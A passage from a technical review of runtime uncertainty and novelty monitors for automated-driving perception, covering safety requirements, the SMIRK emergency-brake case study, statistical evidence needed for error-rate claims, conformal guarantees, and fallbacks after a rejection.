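1. *A* lies inside *D*, so the monitor accepts nothing from outside the ODD.
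2. If the system is uncertain and reports "uncertain", that report counts as a correct output.
3. If the system is certain, its error rate is below a fixed limit.
4. *A* lies inside *C*, so the monitor accepts nothing on which the network is uncertain.

The first and last requirements together mean that *A* ⊆ *D* ∩ *C*. A developer can check them separately, because neither depends on how *D* and *C* overlap. The other two keep the system's overall error rate below the limit:

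*P*(error) = *P*(certain) · *P*(error | certain) + *P*(uncertain) · 0

The zero, which comes from counting every "uncertain" report as correct, is the weakest part of the scheme. A monitor that rejects everything would meet all four requirements, because the set *A* would be empty and an empty set lies inside every other set. The system would then report "uncertain" on every input and the car could never use its camera, so the requirements also need a minimum coverage.

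Counting rejections as zero errors also assumes that they never cause harm. Suppose the limit on the overall error rate is 0.15 percent, and the system reports "uncertain" on 5 percent of inputs and errs on 0.1 percent of the rest. If no rejection counts as an error, the overall rate is 0.095 percent, within the limit. But if 2 percent of the "uncertain" reports lead to an outcome as bad as an error, they add 0.1 percentage points, bringing the total to 0.195 percent, over the limit. An "uncertain" report can count as correct only if separate evidence shows that the fallback is safe.

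There is also a gap between the last two requirements, because a low average error rate over *C* doesn't guarantee a low rate over the smaller set *A*. For example, a network could make 50 errors on 100,000 inputs in *C*, a rate of 0.05 percent. If the monitor accepts 20,000 of these inputs and they include 40 of the errors, the error rate among accepted outputs is 0.2 percent.

Cheng and colleagues also suggest a more direct test that avoids this gap. It checks that the network's selective risk, meaning its error rate on the inputs the monitor accepts at its chosen threshold, is below the limit. The score doesn't have to be a realistic probability for this test. They argue that a low calibration error can't directly support a safety claim, and that pursuing one may lead to needless engineering.

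For evidence, they would use as the population everything that a fleet with the same sensors records over a long period, such as a year. The recordings must include conditions outside the ODD, such as snow, because otherwise no test could show that the monitor wrongly accepts them. Carmakers could collect such data by first selling the sensors in a driver assistance system, which people use in all kinds of conditions, and later upgrading the cars to drive themselves within a narrower ODD.

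Testing the last requirement also requires a measure of certainty that doesn't rely on the network's own confidence, which may be too high. Cheng and colleagues propose adding small random changes to an image and checking both whether the prediction is correct and whether it stays the same. They also note that some ODDs are unsuitable for an image score. If the ODD is Munich, a standard detector is unlikely to distinguish its streets from those of another German city. The ODD should therefore specify things such as the weather and the features of pedestrians.

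Even a detector that meets its targets may not make the vehicle safe. Hodge and colleagues criticise papers that treat a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety, because a system that fails 1 percent of the time can still cause serious hazards. At 30 frames a second, a 1 percent failure rate means about one wrong frame every three seconds.

### From the test to the road

A rejection has to leave enough time for the fallback. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h and a pedestrian is 30 metres ahead. If the car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it needs about 12 metres to stop, which leaves 18 metres, or about 1.3 seconds, for everything that happens before the brakes act. A monitor that waits for ten frames from a camera recording ten frames a second uses one second of that. The developer needs to know the longest possible delay, measured on the vehicle's own computer while it runs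 its other tasks. Hodge and colleagues found that very few papers report running times and that even fewer consider the worst case.

Developers have to test the fallback in the conditions that cause rejections. If low sun blinds the main camera, switching to a second camera that faces the same way may not help, even though the switch works in ordinary light. Until developers have run these tests, the safety argument can't treat a rejection as harmless.

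Developers can also overestimate a monitor by assuming that it fails independently of the model. Suppose a detector makes a dangerous error on 1 percent of frames, and a separate test shows that the monitor overlooks 10 percent of unsuitable frames. Multiplying the two suggests that dangerous errors get past the monitor on 0.1 percent of frames. But if the monitor overlooks exactly the frames that the detector gets wrong, the true figure is 1 percent, because the monitor catches none of the errors. It is safer to measure how many of the detector's actual errors the monitor catches. Developers should also look for shared causes of failure, such as the same camera, training images or computer. Cheng and colleagues point out that the monitor needs even more engineering rigour than the model because it checks the model, although many monitors are themselves learned from data.

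These measurements describe the test conditions. To apply them to the road, the developer has to estimate how often and how far the car will depart from those conditions, which Hodge and colleagues list among the unsolved challenges. After release, the developer needs records that would show when a premise has stopped being true, whether because the world has changed or because the software has. Retraining the perception model may change the range of a feature score, in which case the old threshold and coverage figure no longer apply. A monitor that keeps learning after release can drift from its specification without any deliberate update.

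### SMIRK as a test case

The safety case for SMIRK, the simulated emergency brake, contains enough data to check most of these premises. Borg and colleagues trained the pedestrian detector and the autoencoder on images of two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, and also trained the detector on some images of cylinders. They set the anomaly threshold at 0.004 to reject roughly as many images as there were cylinder images in their validation data, so the threshold depends on the number of cylinder images rather than on how harmful each kind of error is.

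Engineers who had not worked on the model then tested it on 208,884 new images. These showed a businesswoman, a child, a construction worker, cubes and pyramids. The results for the detector alone and for the detector with the anomaly check were:

| Measure | Limit in the written requirements | Detector alone | With anomaly check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False detections per image within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
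| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Five-frame sequences with at least two misses, within 80 m | 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The anomaly check rejected every cube and pyramid that the detector had mistaken for a pedestrian, and without it, SMIRK would have failed the requirement on false detections. But the check also raised the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements. However, they evaluated the result for the sequences against a limit of 3 percent, while their written requirement allows only 1 percent. The detector meets that written requirement only without the anomaly check.

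Almost all the new misses involve the construction worker. The anomaly check added 2,546 misses for him, compared with 203 for the child and 13 for the businesswoman. The detector alone had missed him in only 54 images. All the new misses occurred within 50 metres. The team ran the same scenarios with every figure, so he should appear in about a third of the images at that range. The check therefore rejected him in roughly 8 percent of those images, which is more than the 7 percent of misses that the requirement allows, but the average over the three figures does not show this.

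Road workers belong to SMIRK's ODD, but the autoencoder was not trained on any. It classified one as an anomaly because he looked unlike the training data, even though the detector had usually recognised him. Since a single rejection cancels the braking for the rest of the encounter, this is the most dangerous kind of mistake the monitor can make. If the monitor rejected 8 percent of frames at random, more than half of one-second encounters at ten frames a second would include at least one rejection. Rejections probably come in clusters, which would affect fewer encounters, but the published counts don't show how many.

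The tests of the complete system did not reveal the problem. In all 25 scenarios with pedestrians, SMIRK began braking at the first possible moment, and it avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres away. Slightly altered copies of the scenarios also passed. SMIRK did not brake in any of the 13 scenarios with simple shapes, or in their copies. The construction worker appeared in four of the 25 pedestrian scenarios, which makes eight runs counting the copies. Even if the check rejected him in 8 percent of encounters, all eight runs would pass without a rejection about half the time.

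Diagnostic coverage for SMIRK thus depends on the fault. It was 100 percent for the shapes in these tests, but it is zero for pedestrians that the detector misses, because the anomaly check never runs on them. It is also zero for anything closer than 10 metres, where the team switched the check off because the autoencoder could not reliably distinguish cylinders from pedestrians. At 9 km/h, a car covers 10 metres in four seconds. At lower speeds, a stationary object is already too close for the anomaly check when it comes within the four-second limit, so any false detection makes the car brake.

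The choice of input also determines which faults the score can detect. The team first gave the autoencoder the whole image, and the score showed promise at detecting nightfall and heavy fog. But a simple shape on the road changed the score too little to stand out from the background. They then used only the contents of the detector's bounding box, stretched to the usual proportions of a pedestrian. This worked for the shapes, but the new score uses much less of the scene to detect that the car has left its ODD.

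Timing is one of the better-supported premises. The longest processing time in the system tests was 51.6 milliseconds, well below the 100 milliseconds available for each frame, although the longest time observed in a simulator may not be the longest possible in a car. The fallback has much less support. Borg and colleagues argue that the human driver can control the car after a rejection, but SMIRK has no way to warn the driver, and an emergency brake is most valuable when the driver hasn't noticed the pedestrian. The monitor may still be worth having, since a driver has almost no chance to counteract false braking. To show this, the developers would have to weigh the false braking it prevents against the additional pedestrians it causes SMIRK to miss, but in the safety case they only check each against its own limit.

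### An argument for a learning agent

Eilers, Burton and colleagues, in *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions*, build a similar argument for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Their agents must reach a goal on a ten-by-ten grid while avoiding obstacles. A monitor counts how many members of an ensemble choose each action and treats the situation as uncertain if the votes are spread evenly over the actions.

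But agents can also disagree when two routes are equally good. To correct for this, the monitor repeats the calculation with a familiar obstacle in place of the unfamiliar one and subtracts the disagreement that remains. Averaged over all positions of the agent and the obstacle, the results were:

| Monitor | Dangerous moves not flagged | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.16% | None |
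| Ensemble disagreement | 0.39% | 11.5% |
| Disagreement with the correction | 0.25% | 11.2% |

The corrected monitor caught about 94 percent of the dangerous moves, and the simpler one caught 91 percent. Only the corrected monitor would support a safety claim that fewer than 3 in 1,000 moves hit the unfamiliar obstacle. Eilers and colleagues present this as an iterative process in which developers look for "defeaters", or reasons the argument could be wrong, and improve the system or the evidence until they have dealt with them.

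Two defeaters remain in their own example. The calculation assumes that the agent takes a safe detour after every alarm. Cheng and colleagues make the same assumption when they count "uncertain" as correct. The correction also replaces the unfamiliar obstacle, so someone must know which obstacle that is. The experimenters knew, but a vehicle that already had this information would have little need for the monitor. The simpler score doesn't have this problem, though Hodge and colleagues consider ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout insufficient for most safety-critical uses during operation. They see a role for these methods in testing before release and in systems with low safety requirements.

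### What the standards ask

ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, while ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed, for example because a network has never learned to recognise dogs. Borg and colleagues, who worked from a draft of ISO 21448, describe a repeating process in which developers look for conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour, test known hazardous scenarios, search for unknown ones, and change the system if the remaining risk is too high. Adding a rejection monitor can be one such change. The company itself has to decide how to collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient.

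ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, builds on both standards to cover AI in road vehicles. It calls for an assurance argument for the AI system and deals with measures during operation. UL 4600, whose third edition dates from 2023, applies to autonomous products in general. It requires a safety case, independent assessment, and indicators that show during operation whether the claims in the case still hold. For a monitor, one such indicator could be how often engineers later find dangerous errors in outputs it accepted.

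The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) comes closest to describing a score. In the second issue of its machine learning guidance (2024), EASA asks applicants to monitor whether inputs stay within the operational design domain, in both range and distribution, and whether outputs stay within their performance limits. In November 2025, it proposed more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI.

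None of these documents sets a minimum diagnostic coverage for an uncertainty or anomaly score. In 2023, Burton and Herd found no consensus in industry on which methods are sufficient to evaluate machine learning in safety-critical functions. In 2025, Hodge and colleagues were still calling for a standard that defines how to verify and validate OOD detection for autonomous systems.

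## How much evidence would be enough?

If a standard did set a limit, such as at most one error in 10,000 accepted outputs, the developer would need enough test data to show that the monitor meets it. The amount needed can be calculated fairly exactly if the test data resembles what the car will encounter and the samples are independent, but both conditions are hard to satisfy on the road.

### Choosing a threshold and checking it

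Developers choose a threshold by running the monitor on labelled data and comparing the results at many values. The best result is partly due to luck. Suppose 20 candidate thresholds all narrowly fail the requirement, and each has a 5 percent chance of appearing to meet it. If the results were independent, at least one candidate would appear to pass 64 percent of the time. Neighbouring thresholds accept many of the same outputs, so the true figure is lower, but the chosen threshold will still tend to look better than it is.

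The remedy is to test the chosen threshold on data that wasn't used to choose it. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, do this for a lidar detector that rejects uncertain detections of cars. They use separate data for setting the candidate thresholds, selecting one and testing it. In an earlier paper, they selected thresholds using all their frames, which left none for testing. The developer also has to freeze the model and the score before the test, because changing either after seeing the results turns the test data into selection data.

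### Zero errors in 30,000 samples

If a model has a true error rate of *b* among its accepted outputs, the chance that *n* independent accepted outputs are all correct is (1 − *b*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the highest error rate that an error-free test cannot rule out at 95 percent confidence:

(1 − *b*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *b* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To claim at most one error in 10,000, a developer therefore needs about 30,000 accepted outputs with no errors. *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2022) uses the same limit in a factory example, where fewer than 1 in 10,000 products may leave the plant with a defect. A system that processes 30 camera frames a second could meet this limit and still make an error about every five and a half minutes.

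One error in the test raises the required number of samples to about 47,000, and two errors raise it to about 63,000. The developer has to set the test size beforehand, because extending the test after every error gives a bad system extra chances to pass. Even a system with a true error rate of 1 in 20,000, half the allowed rate, has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 30,000 samples without an error.

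The same formula applies to diagnostic coverage, with faults as the samples. To show that a monitor misses at most 5 percent of the occurrences of a fault, the developer needs 59 independent examples, all of them detected. A limit of 0.1 percent requires about 3,000. If the fault occurs on one frame in 1,000, finding that many means searching about 3 million frames. Engineers can stage the fault to save time, but the result then applies only to faults like the staged ones.

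### Consecutive frames

At 30 frames a second, 30,000 frames are less than 17 minutes of video. A drive that short down one road is far too little evidence for a 1-in-10,000 error rate, although the formula seems to allow it. The formula assumes that each sample is drawn independently from everything the car might meet, but consecutive frames show the same street in the same light. If the detector gets one frame right, it will probably get the next one right too, so the next frame adds little evidence.

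The more strongly errors are correlated between frames, the less information the frames carry. Suppose errors on neighbouring frames have a correlation of 0.95, and the correlation falls by the same factor with each additional frame of separation. The variance of the measured error rate is then (1 + 0.95)/(1 − 0.95) = 39 times what it would be for independent frames. The 30,000 frames carry about as much information as 770 independent ones, which would support a limit of roughly 0.4 percent instead of 0.01 percent.

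It is safer to count each continuous recording as one sample. Patel and Jung did this when they tested their detector on nuScenes and on KITTI, another public collection of driving recordings, and neither collection was large enough to show that the detector met any of the limits they considered. If a car's surroundings changed enough to yield one independent sample a minute, 30,000 samples would take 500 hours of driving.

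Ignoring the dependence can also make a monitor underestimate uncertainty during operation. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* combines up to ten images of the same traffic sign as a car approaches it. When the study multiplied the uncertainties of the single images, almost all the resulting estimates were too low, because the same haze or dirty lens affected every image.

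### Guaranteed selective risk

Labels are expensive, so a developer may want to choose a threshold and obtain a guarantee from the same data. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give an algorithm for this:

1. Sort the *m* labelled images by the model's confidence and try the threshold in the middle.
2. Count the errors *E* among the *n* accepted images, and calculate the highest error rate *b* that is still plausible.
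3. If *b* is below the target, lower the bar to accept more images. Otherwise, raise it. Repeat about log₂ *m* times.

The calculation in the second step solves

Σⱼ₌₀ᴱ C(*n*, *j*) *b*ʲ (1 − *b*)ⁿ⁻ʲ = *δ*/*k*

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* of *n* images, *δ* is the permitted chance that the guarantee fails, and *k* is the number of thresholds tried. With no errors, the left side reduces to (1 − *b*)ⁿ. Dividing *δ* by *k* compensates for the repeated attempts, at a price. For the 1-in-10,000 claim at 95 percent confidence, *k* is 16, and the developer needs about 58,000 accepted outputs without an error instead of 30,000.

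Geifman and El-Yaniv tried the algorithm on a CIFAR-10 network that was 93.5 percent accurate, using about 5,000 images and a confidence level of 99.9 percent. For a target error rate of 1 percent, the chosen threshold accepted 78.6 percent of a separate test set, and the network misclassified 0.92 percent of the accepted images. For a target of 2 percent, the threshold accepted 84.7 percent. With so few images, the algorithm could not have guaranteed an error rate below about 0.2 percent even if the network had made no errors.

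The guarantee holds even if the score is poor, because it comes from counting errors. A poor score only reduces coverage. The guarantee requires independent samples from the distribution the model will face in use. It limits only the average error rate over all accepted inputs, so a model could meet a 1 percent limit overall while misreading 8 percent of the accepted images of construction workers.

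*Learn then Test* (2021) extends the approach to other kinds of error, such as the share of wrong boxes in a frame, and Patel and Jung use it to select their thresholds. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) covers the acceptance rate together with the selective risk. Its guarantee doesn't hold for data from a different distribution.

### Uncertainty wrappers

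An uncertainty wrapper, which Kläs and Sembach introduced in 2019, gives a separate upper limit on the model's error rate for each kind of situation. It treats the model as a black box and uses information about conditions such as rain, darkness or a dirty lens. A decision tree divides the conditions into groups within which the model errs about equally often. Engineers then count the model's errors in each group on new data and calculate the upper limit at a chosen confidence level. During operation, the wrapper finds the group that matches the current conditions and reports its limit as the uncertainty.

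A second part of the wrapper, the scope model, estimates the probability that the car is outside the conditions the wrapped model was built for. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* states that the data that sets the limits must represent the intended conditions and must not have been used to build the tree.

In the traffic-sign study, the classifier's error rate was 7.9 percent on single images and 5.6 percent after a majority vote over the images seen so far. The wrapper placed 65.9 percent of cases in its best leaf, where the error rate was at most 0.72 percent at 99.9 percent confidence. Every leaf had at least 200 samples. At that confidence, 200 samples without an error show only that the error rate is at most 3.4 percent, so the best leaf must have had many more.

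The samples came from 392 approaches to a sign, which the team copied 28 times with different simulated weather. If each approach counted as one sample, even a perfect record on all 392 would support a limit no lower than about 1.7 percent. The simulated weather adds some variety but no new signs, so the figure of 0.72 percent is probably too optimistic. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) has a similar problem, because its limits are based on 2.3 million blood cells from only 33 people.

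Neither study built a scope model, because all the data in both studies came from the intended conditions. The results therefore support the limits within those conditions, but they don't show how well a wrapper would detect that a car had left them.

### Conformal p-values

A monitor that looks for unfamiliar inputs needs a different kind of guarantee. Conformal prediction is a family of methods that compare a new score with scores from a calibration set, which consists of familiar inputs that the model did not train on. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study how to turn the comparison into a p-value. For a score that rises with unfamiliarity,

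*p* = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one) / (*n* + 1)

If 9 of 999 calibration scores are at least as high as the new input's score, *p* is (1 + 9)/(999 + 1) = 0.01. The score of a new input from the same distribution as the calibration set is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 1 percent chance of being in the top ten. A monitor that rejects whenever *p* is 0.01 or less therefore has a false alarm rate of 1 percent. This holds for any score and any model, and the only assumption is exchangeability, which means that the order of the inputs carries no information.

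The 1 percent false alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets a developer might have collected. A developer has only one, and nearly half of all sets of 999 scores give a true rate above 1 percent, while one in twenty gives a rate above about 1.6 percent. Bates and colleagues therefore also construct stricter p-values that are valid for a given calibration set with a stated confidence, and *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) shows how to calculate such a threshold for a chosen false alarm rate. With 999 scores, a developer can be 95 percent confident that the false alarm rate is at most 1 percent if the monitor rejects only when *p* is 0.005 or less.

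The smallest samples that can support a limit of 1 percent are as follows. All rows assume independent samples, and all except the fourth have a confidence of 95 percent:

| Method | What it limits | Smallest sample |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed threshold with a separate test | Errors among accepted outputs | 299 accepted outputs, no errors |
| Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm | Errors among accepted outputs | About 530 accepted outputs, no errors |
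| Uncertainty wrapper | Errors within one leaf | 299 outputs in that leaf, no errors |
| Conformal p-value, on average | False alarms on familiar inputs | 99 familiar inputs |
| Conformal p-value, for one calibration set | False alarms on familiar inputs | 299 familiar inputs |

Even a low limit on the false-alarm rate per frame allows frequent alarms over a whole run. Robotics researchers avoid this by calibrating on whole runs. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) limits the chance of a false alarm at any point during a successful run, and *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) does the same with a threshold that changes during the run. Treating a run as one sample also removes the problem of dependent frames. But both guarantees assume that new runs resemble the calibration runs, and a robot may later be given a task that did not exist when engineers set the threshold.

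On average, conformal methods work quite well on dependent data. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) shows that they remain nearly valid if the dependence between observations fades as the time between them grows and the process doesn't change. *Predictive inference for time series* (2025) reports that the loss of coverage appears to be inversely proportional to the size of the calibration set and to grow with how long past values continue to affect later ones.

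The result of a single test varies much more. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, consider forecast intervals for electricity demand that should contain the true value 90 percent of the time but do so only 85 percent of the time. With 1,000 independent calibration points and 1,000 independent test points, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points, so the shortfall is strong evidence of a fault. With the correlation from the video example, the standard error would be 8.4 points and the shortfall would be unremarkable. Zhai and colleagues estimate the true standard error by dividing the calibration data into long blocks and measuring how much the blocks differ.

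### Misses have no such limit

Nothing in the table limits the share of *novel* inputs that a monitor accepts. If the score were a random number unrelated to the image, a conformal threshold set for 1 percent false alarms would still produce exactly that rate, so the guarantee would be valid. But the monitor would catch only 1 percent of unfamiliar objects, which would make it useless for detecting them.

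The calibration set contains only familiar inputs, so it can't show how high unfamiliar inputs will score. To limit misses in the same way, a developer would need a random sample of the novel things the car will encounter. No such sample exists, because the objects a developer has already collected can't represent those nobody has thought of.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) uses a conformal threshold in a safety filter for robots and acknowledges that the guarantee applies only to in-distribution data. It adds that a score above the threshold can be "reliably classified as OOD" because familiar inputs rarely score so high. This doesn't follow if novel inputs are even rarer than high-scoring familiar ones, because most alarms can then be false. For the same reason, most rejections are needless when errors are rare.

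Objects of known classes are easier, because developers can collect labelled examples of objects the detector missed. Even so, *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that conformal guarantees for detectors cover missed objects only under certain conditions. Developers can calibrate the detector's confidence threshold on the share of objects found. Another approach enlarges the predicted boxes until they cover the missed objects, but this fails on images where the detector has drawn no box. In a study of railway signals that used this method, two of three detectors could not reach the target for this reason.

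### Tests on chosen OOD datasets

Developers usually estimate misses by testing with unfamiliar data they choose themselves. *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate* (Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to produce such data. Engineers can corrupt familiar images, for example with simulated weather, or leave a class out of the training data and present it later as new. Farhad and colleagues corrupt traffic-sign images and use them to fit a curve that converts the statistical distance between training and operational data into an expected error rate. A different set of corruptions could give a different curve.

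Such tests are good at showing that a monitor fails. If it accepts half the deer images, the failure is clear without further statistics. The tests can also support a narrow positive claim. If the monitor flags 300 independent deer images without a miss, it probably misses at most 1 percent of deer under similar conditions.

Evidence for a claim about new objects in general should be counted in kinds of object rather than images. SMIRK's monitor rejected every cube and pyramid that the detector had mistaken for a pedestrian, but those are only two kinds. A developer who tested 59 kinds without a miss could claim that the monitor misses at most 5 percent of kinds, but only if the 59 were drawn at random from everything that might turn up on a road. The draw is never random, because people choose test objects they can think of and find pictures of.

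The year of fleet recordings that Cheng and colleagues propose would come closer, because novel objects would appear in it about as often as they do on the road. But it would contain few examples of each novel object, and none of the objects that first appear the following year.

### When conditions change

A guarantee can still hold after a known change in conditions if the calibration data includes some of the new conditions. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) gives more weight to the kinds of calibration samples that will be more common in use. If night scenes make up 2 percent of the calibration data but half of the driving, each night scene gets a weight of 25 and each day scene a weight of about 0.5. The estimate then depends so heavily on the few night scenes that 30,000 weighted samples are only as informative as about 2,350 unweighted ones. Weighting cannot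 account for snow if the calibration data contains none. The paper also leaves open how to guarantee a limit when the developer has to estimate the weights, as is usually necessary for road driving.

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) instead describes a method that updates the evidence during operation. People label a random sample of recent inputs, and the method calculates an upper limit on the selective risk that stays valid however often they check it. This helps a fleet operator, but it doesn't help a car decide about the current frame.

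Patel and Jung take a threshold selected at close range or in clear weather, apply it unchanged to distant cars or rain, and test whether the share of wrong detections stays within the limit. The answer can be yes, no or undetermined. When they treated frames as independent, the detector exceeded the limit in some of the tests at long range and in rain. The AUROC did not fall in rain, so a developer who watched only that measure would have had no warning. Where the old threshold did meet the limit, it rejected most of the correct detections. This is possible because a frame with no accepted detections counts as free of errors.

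There are fewer options for changes that nobody can specify beforehand. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) notes that a guarantee that assumes nothing about the data can't hold after an arbitrary change unless the system may sometimes decline to act. Rejection is one way for the system to do this.

### Evidence expires when the model changes

Engineers often retrain a perception model without changing its monitor. If they then multiply the monitor's old coverage figure by the new model's lower error rate, they assume that the monitor's coverage hasn't changed. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) tested this assumption in a driving simulator. A neural network drove the car, and a separate monitor without machine learning used lidar to detect obstacles and brake. The researchers saved the network at five stages of training and ran each version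 through the same 2,400 scenarios, with and without the monitor.

The second and fifth versions compare as follows:

| Traffic | Version | Crashes per km without monitor | Share of crashes prevented | Crashes per km with monitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | Second | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal | Fifth | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Second | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
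| Twice as many vehicles | Fifth | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

Further training made the network safer on its own in both settings. With the monitor active, however, the car crashed slightly more often in normal traffic and 18 percent more often in heavy traffic. The network had learned to avoid many of the situations that the monitor could handle, so a larger share of the remaining ones were too difficult for the monitor. Averaged over four traffic settings, the predicted crash rate for the fifth version, based on the old coverage figure, was 0.107 per kilometre, while the rate in simulation was 0.174.

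The simulated car was far worse than any real one, and Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how often it does. The experiment also left out accidents that the monitor might cause by braking. Still, developers can't assume in a safety argument that the effect is absent. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers must assess the model and the monitor together after every change to the model, which is much more work than testing each separately.

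Developers can reduce that work by replaying old recordings through the new perception model, as long as engineers have not used those recordings for training. But reusing the recordings weakens the evidence. To test ten successive models on the same data with an overall confidence of 95 percent, a developer would need about 53,000 error-free samples for the 1-in-10,000 claim, and the engineers must not learn from the results between tests. Replaying also doesn't help when the new software drives differently, because the car then gets into situations that the old recordings don't contain, as happened with the fifth version of the network.

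## What should happen after a rejection or a novelty flag?

Rejecting an output reduces risk only if the fallback is safer than acting on that output. After a rejection, the car is still moving and has less information than before. SMIRK's cancelled braking shows that the fallback may not be safer.

A fallback can fail even when detection works. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that an empty robotaxi reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit on April 20, 2026. The car detected possibly impassable water, slowed down and drove on. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might slow but not stop for such water on faster roads. The filing doesn't mention an uncertainty or anomaly score, but a better one would have helped little, since the car had already detected the water.

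### Fallbacks and their hazards

The following table compares the usual fallbacks for a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The times for the two human fallbacks are assumptions, and real times vary widely. None of the times includes the monitor's delay.

| Fallback | Time | Distance travelled | Main hazard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use another sensor | 0.1 s (one frame) | 2 m | The same conditions may affect both sensors |
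| Slow to 10 m/s, braking at 3 m/s² | 3.3 s | 50 m | The car keeps moving towards the danger |
| Emergency stop, braking at 8 m/s² | 2.5 s | 25 m | A following vehicle may hit the car |
| Gentle stop, braking at 3 m/s² | 6.7 s | 67 m | The car may end up standing in a busy lane |
| Hand over to a driver | 5 s | 100 m | The driver may not be ready |
| Ask a remote operator | 10 s | 200 m | The connection may fail, or the view may be too limited |

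Switching sensors is the quickest option and may not disturb traffic, but the second sensor has to supply the same information. In fog, radar can replace a camera's estimate of the distance to a truck, but it can't read a sign that says the ramp is closed.

Slowing down is a sensible response when the car can't identify the problem, because halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter and gives the perception model twice as many frames per metre of road. It is the wrong response to deep water, which is dangerous even at low speed.

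Whether stopping is safe depends on the car's speed and surroundings. *Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components* (Esen and Liao, 2023) describes a simulated valet parking system. The car drives at no more than 2.8 m/s and can brake at 7 m/s², so it stops within about 0.6 metres. A monitor compares the object detector's output with separate estimates of depth and motion. When an unknown object such as an animal was placed in the car park, the detector usually failed to recognise it, but the monitor raised its risk level and another component stopped the car. Esen and Liao treat a stationary car as safe, and their safety goal excludes collisions that happen while it stands still. That is reasonable in a car park. At 20 m/s, the same braking would take about 29 metres and leave the car standing where other drivers don't expect it.

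Pulling over to the shoulder avoids that hazard but requires the car to find the shoulder and check that it is empty. If low sun has blinded the camera, the car may be unable to do either. Developers therefore need to know which parts of the perception system each fallback still depends on.

A handover to a person has a similar problem. The automated system must keep driving during the five seconds that a driver needs to look up and understand the scene, but it has just rejected the output it would normally use, so it needs another fallback to cover the handover. A remote operator takes even longer and is more useful once the car has slowed or stopped, for instance to decide whether a lane is closed. Requests may also arrive together. If sudden snow triggers 500 requests within ten minutes and each takes an operator one minute, the company needs 50 operators at once.

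Some researchers use foundation models to choose the fallback. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024), Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues use a fast classifier to check each observation for anomalies, based on the vectors a language model uses to represent text. If the classifier finds an anomaly, a slower language model reasons about the scene and selects a fallback. Meanwhile, the planner keeps the robot on a path from which all the candidate fallbacks are still possible. If the slow model takes two seconds, a drone flying at 5 m/s travels 10 metres before it gets an answer, so it must not pass its only landing site in that time. This approach could help where the right response depends on what the strange object is, as with the flood. Developers can test each fallback in advance, but not every choice the language model might make.

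### Ten metres before any reaction

Many monitors wait for several suspicious frames before they reject anything. At 10 frames a second, waiting for five frames takes half a second, and a car at 20 m/s covers 10 metres in that time. If computation then takes 0.05 seconds and the brakes take 0.2 seconds to act, the car travels another 5 metres. Braking at 8 m/s² takes 25 metres more, so the car stops after 40 metres in total, compared with 32 metres if the monitor acts on a single frame.

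If an obstacle comes into view 35 metres ahead, a car with the single-frame monitor stops 3 metres short of it, while a car with the five-frame monitor hits it at about 32 km/h.

Waiting does reduce false alarms. Suppose the score passes the threshold on 80 percent of bad frames and 5 percent of good ones, independently from frame to frame. Three possible rules compare as follows:

| Rule | False alarm in five good frames | Alarm in five bad frames | Distance before the earliest alarm |
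| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any one frame | 22.6% | 99.97% | 2 m |
| Three of five frames | 0.12% | 94.2% | 6 m |
| All five frames | 0.00003% | 32.8% | 10 m |

The benefit of requiring three frames out of five depends on how independent the frames are. If they are independent, the rule removes nearly all the false alarms, with a small loss of detection and another 4 metres travelled before the system responds. In the opposite extreme, where all five frames always give the same result, every rule has a false alarm rate of 5 percent and a detection rate of 80 percent, so the stricter rules add only delay. Real frames are not independent, so developers have to measure the benefit on real sequences.

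A monitor can also wait for less time when the score is very high. A method from industrial quality control, the cumulative sum, adds up how far the score exceeds a reference value *r*:

*Sₜ* = max(0, *Sₜ*₋₁ + *sₜ* − *r*)

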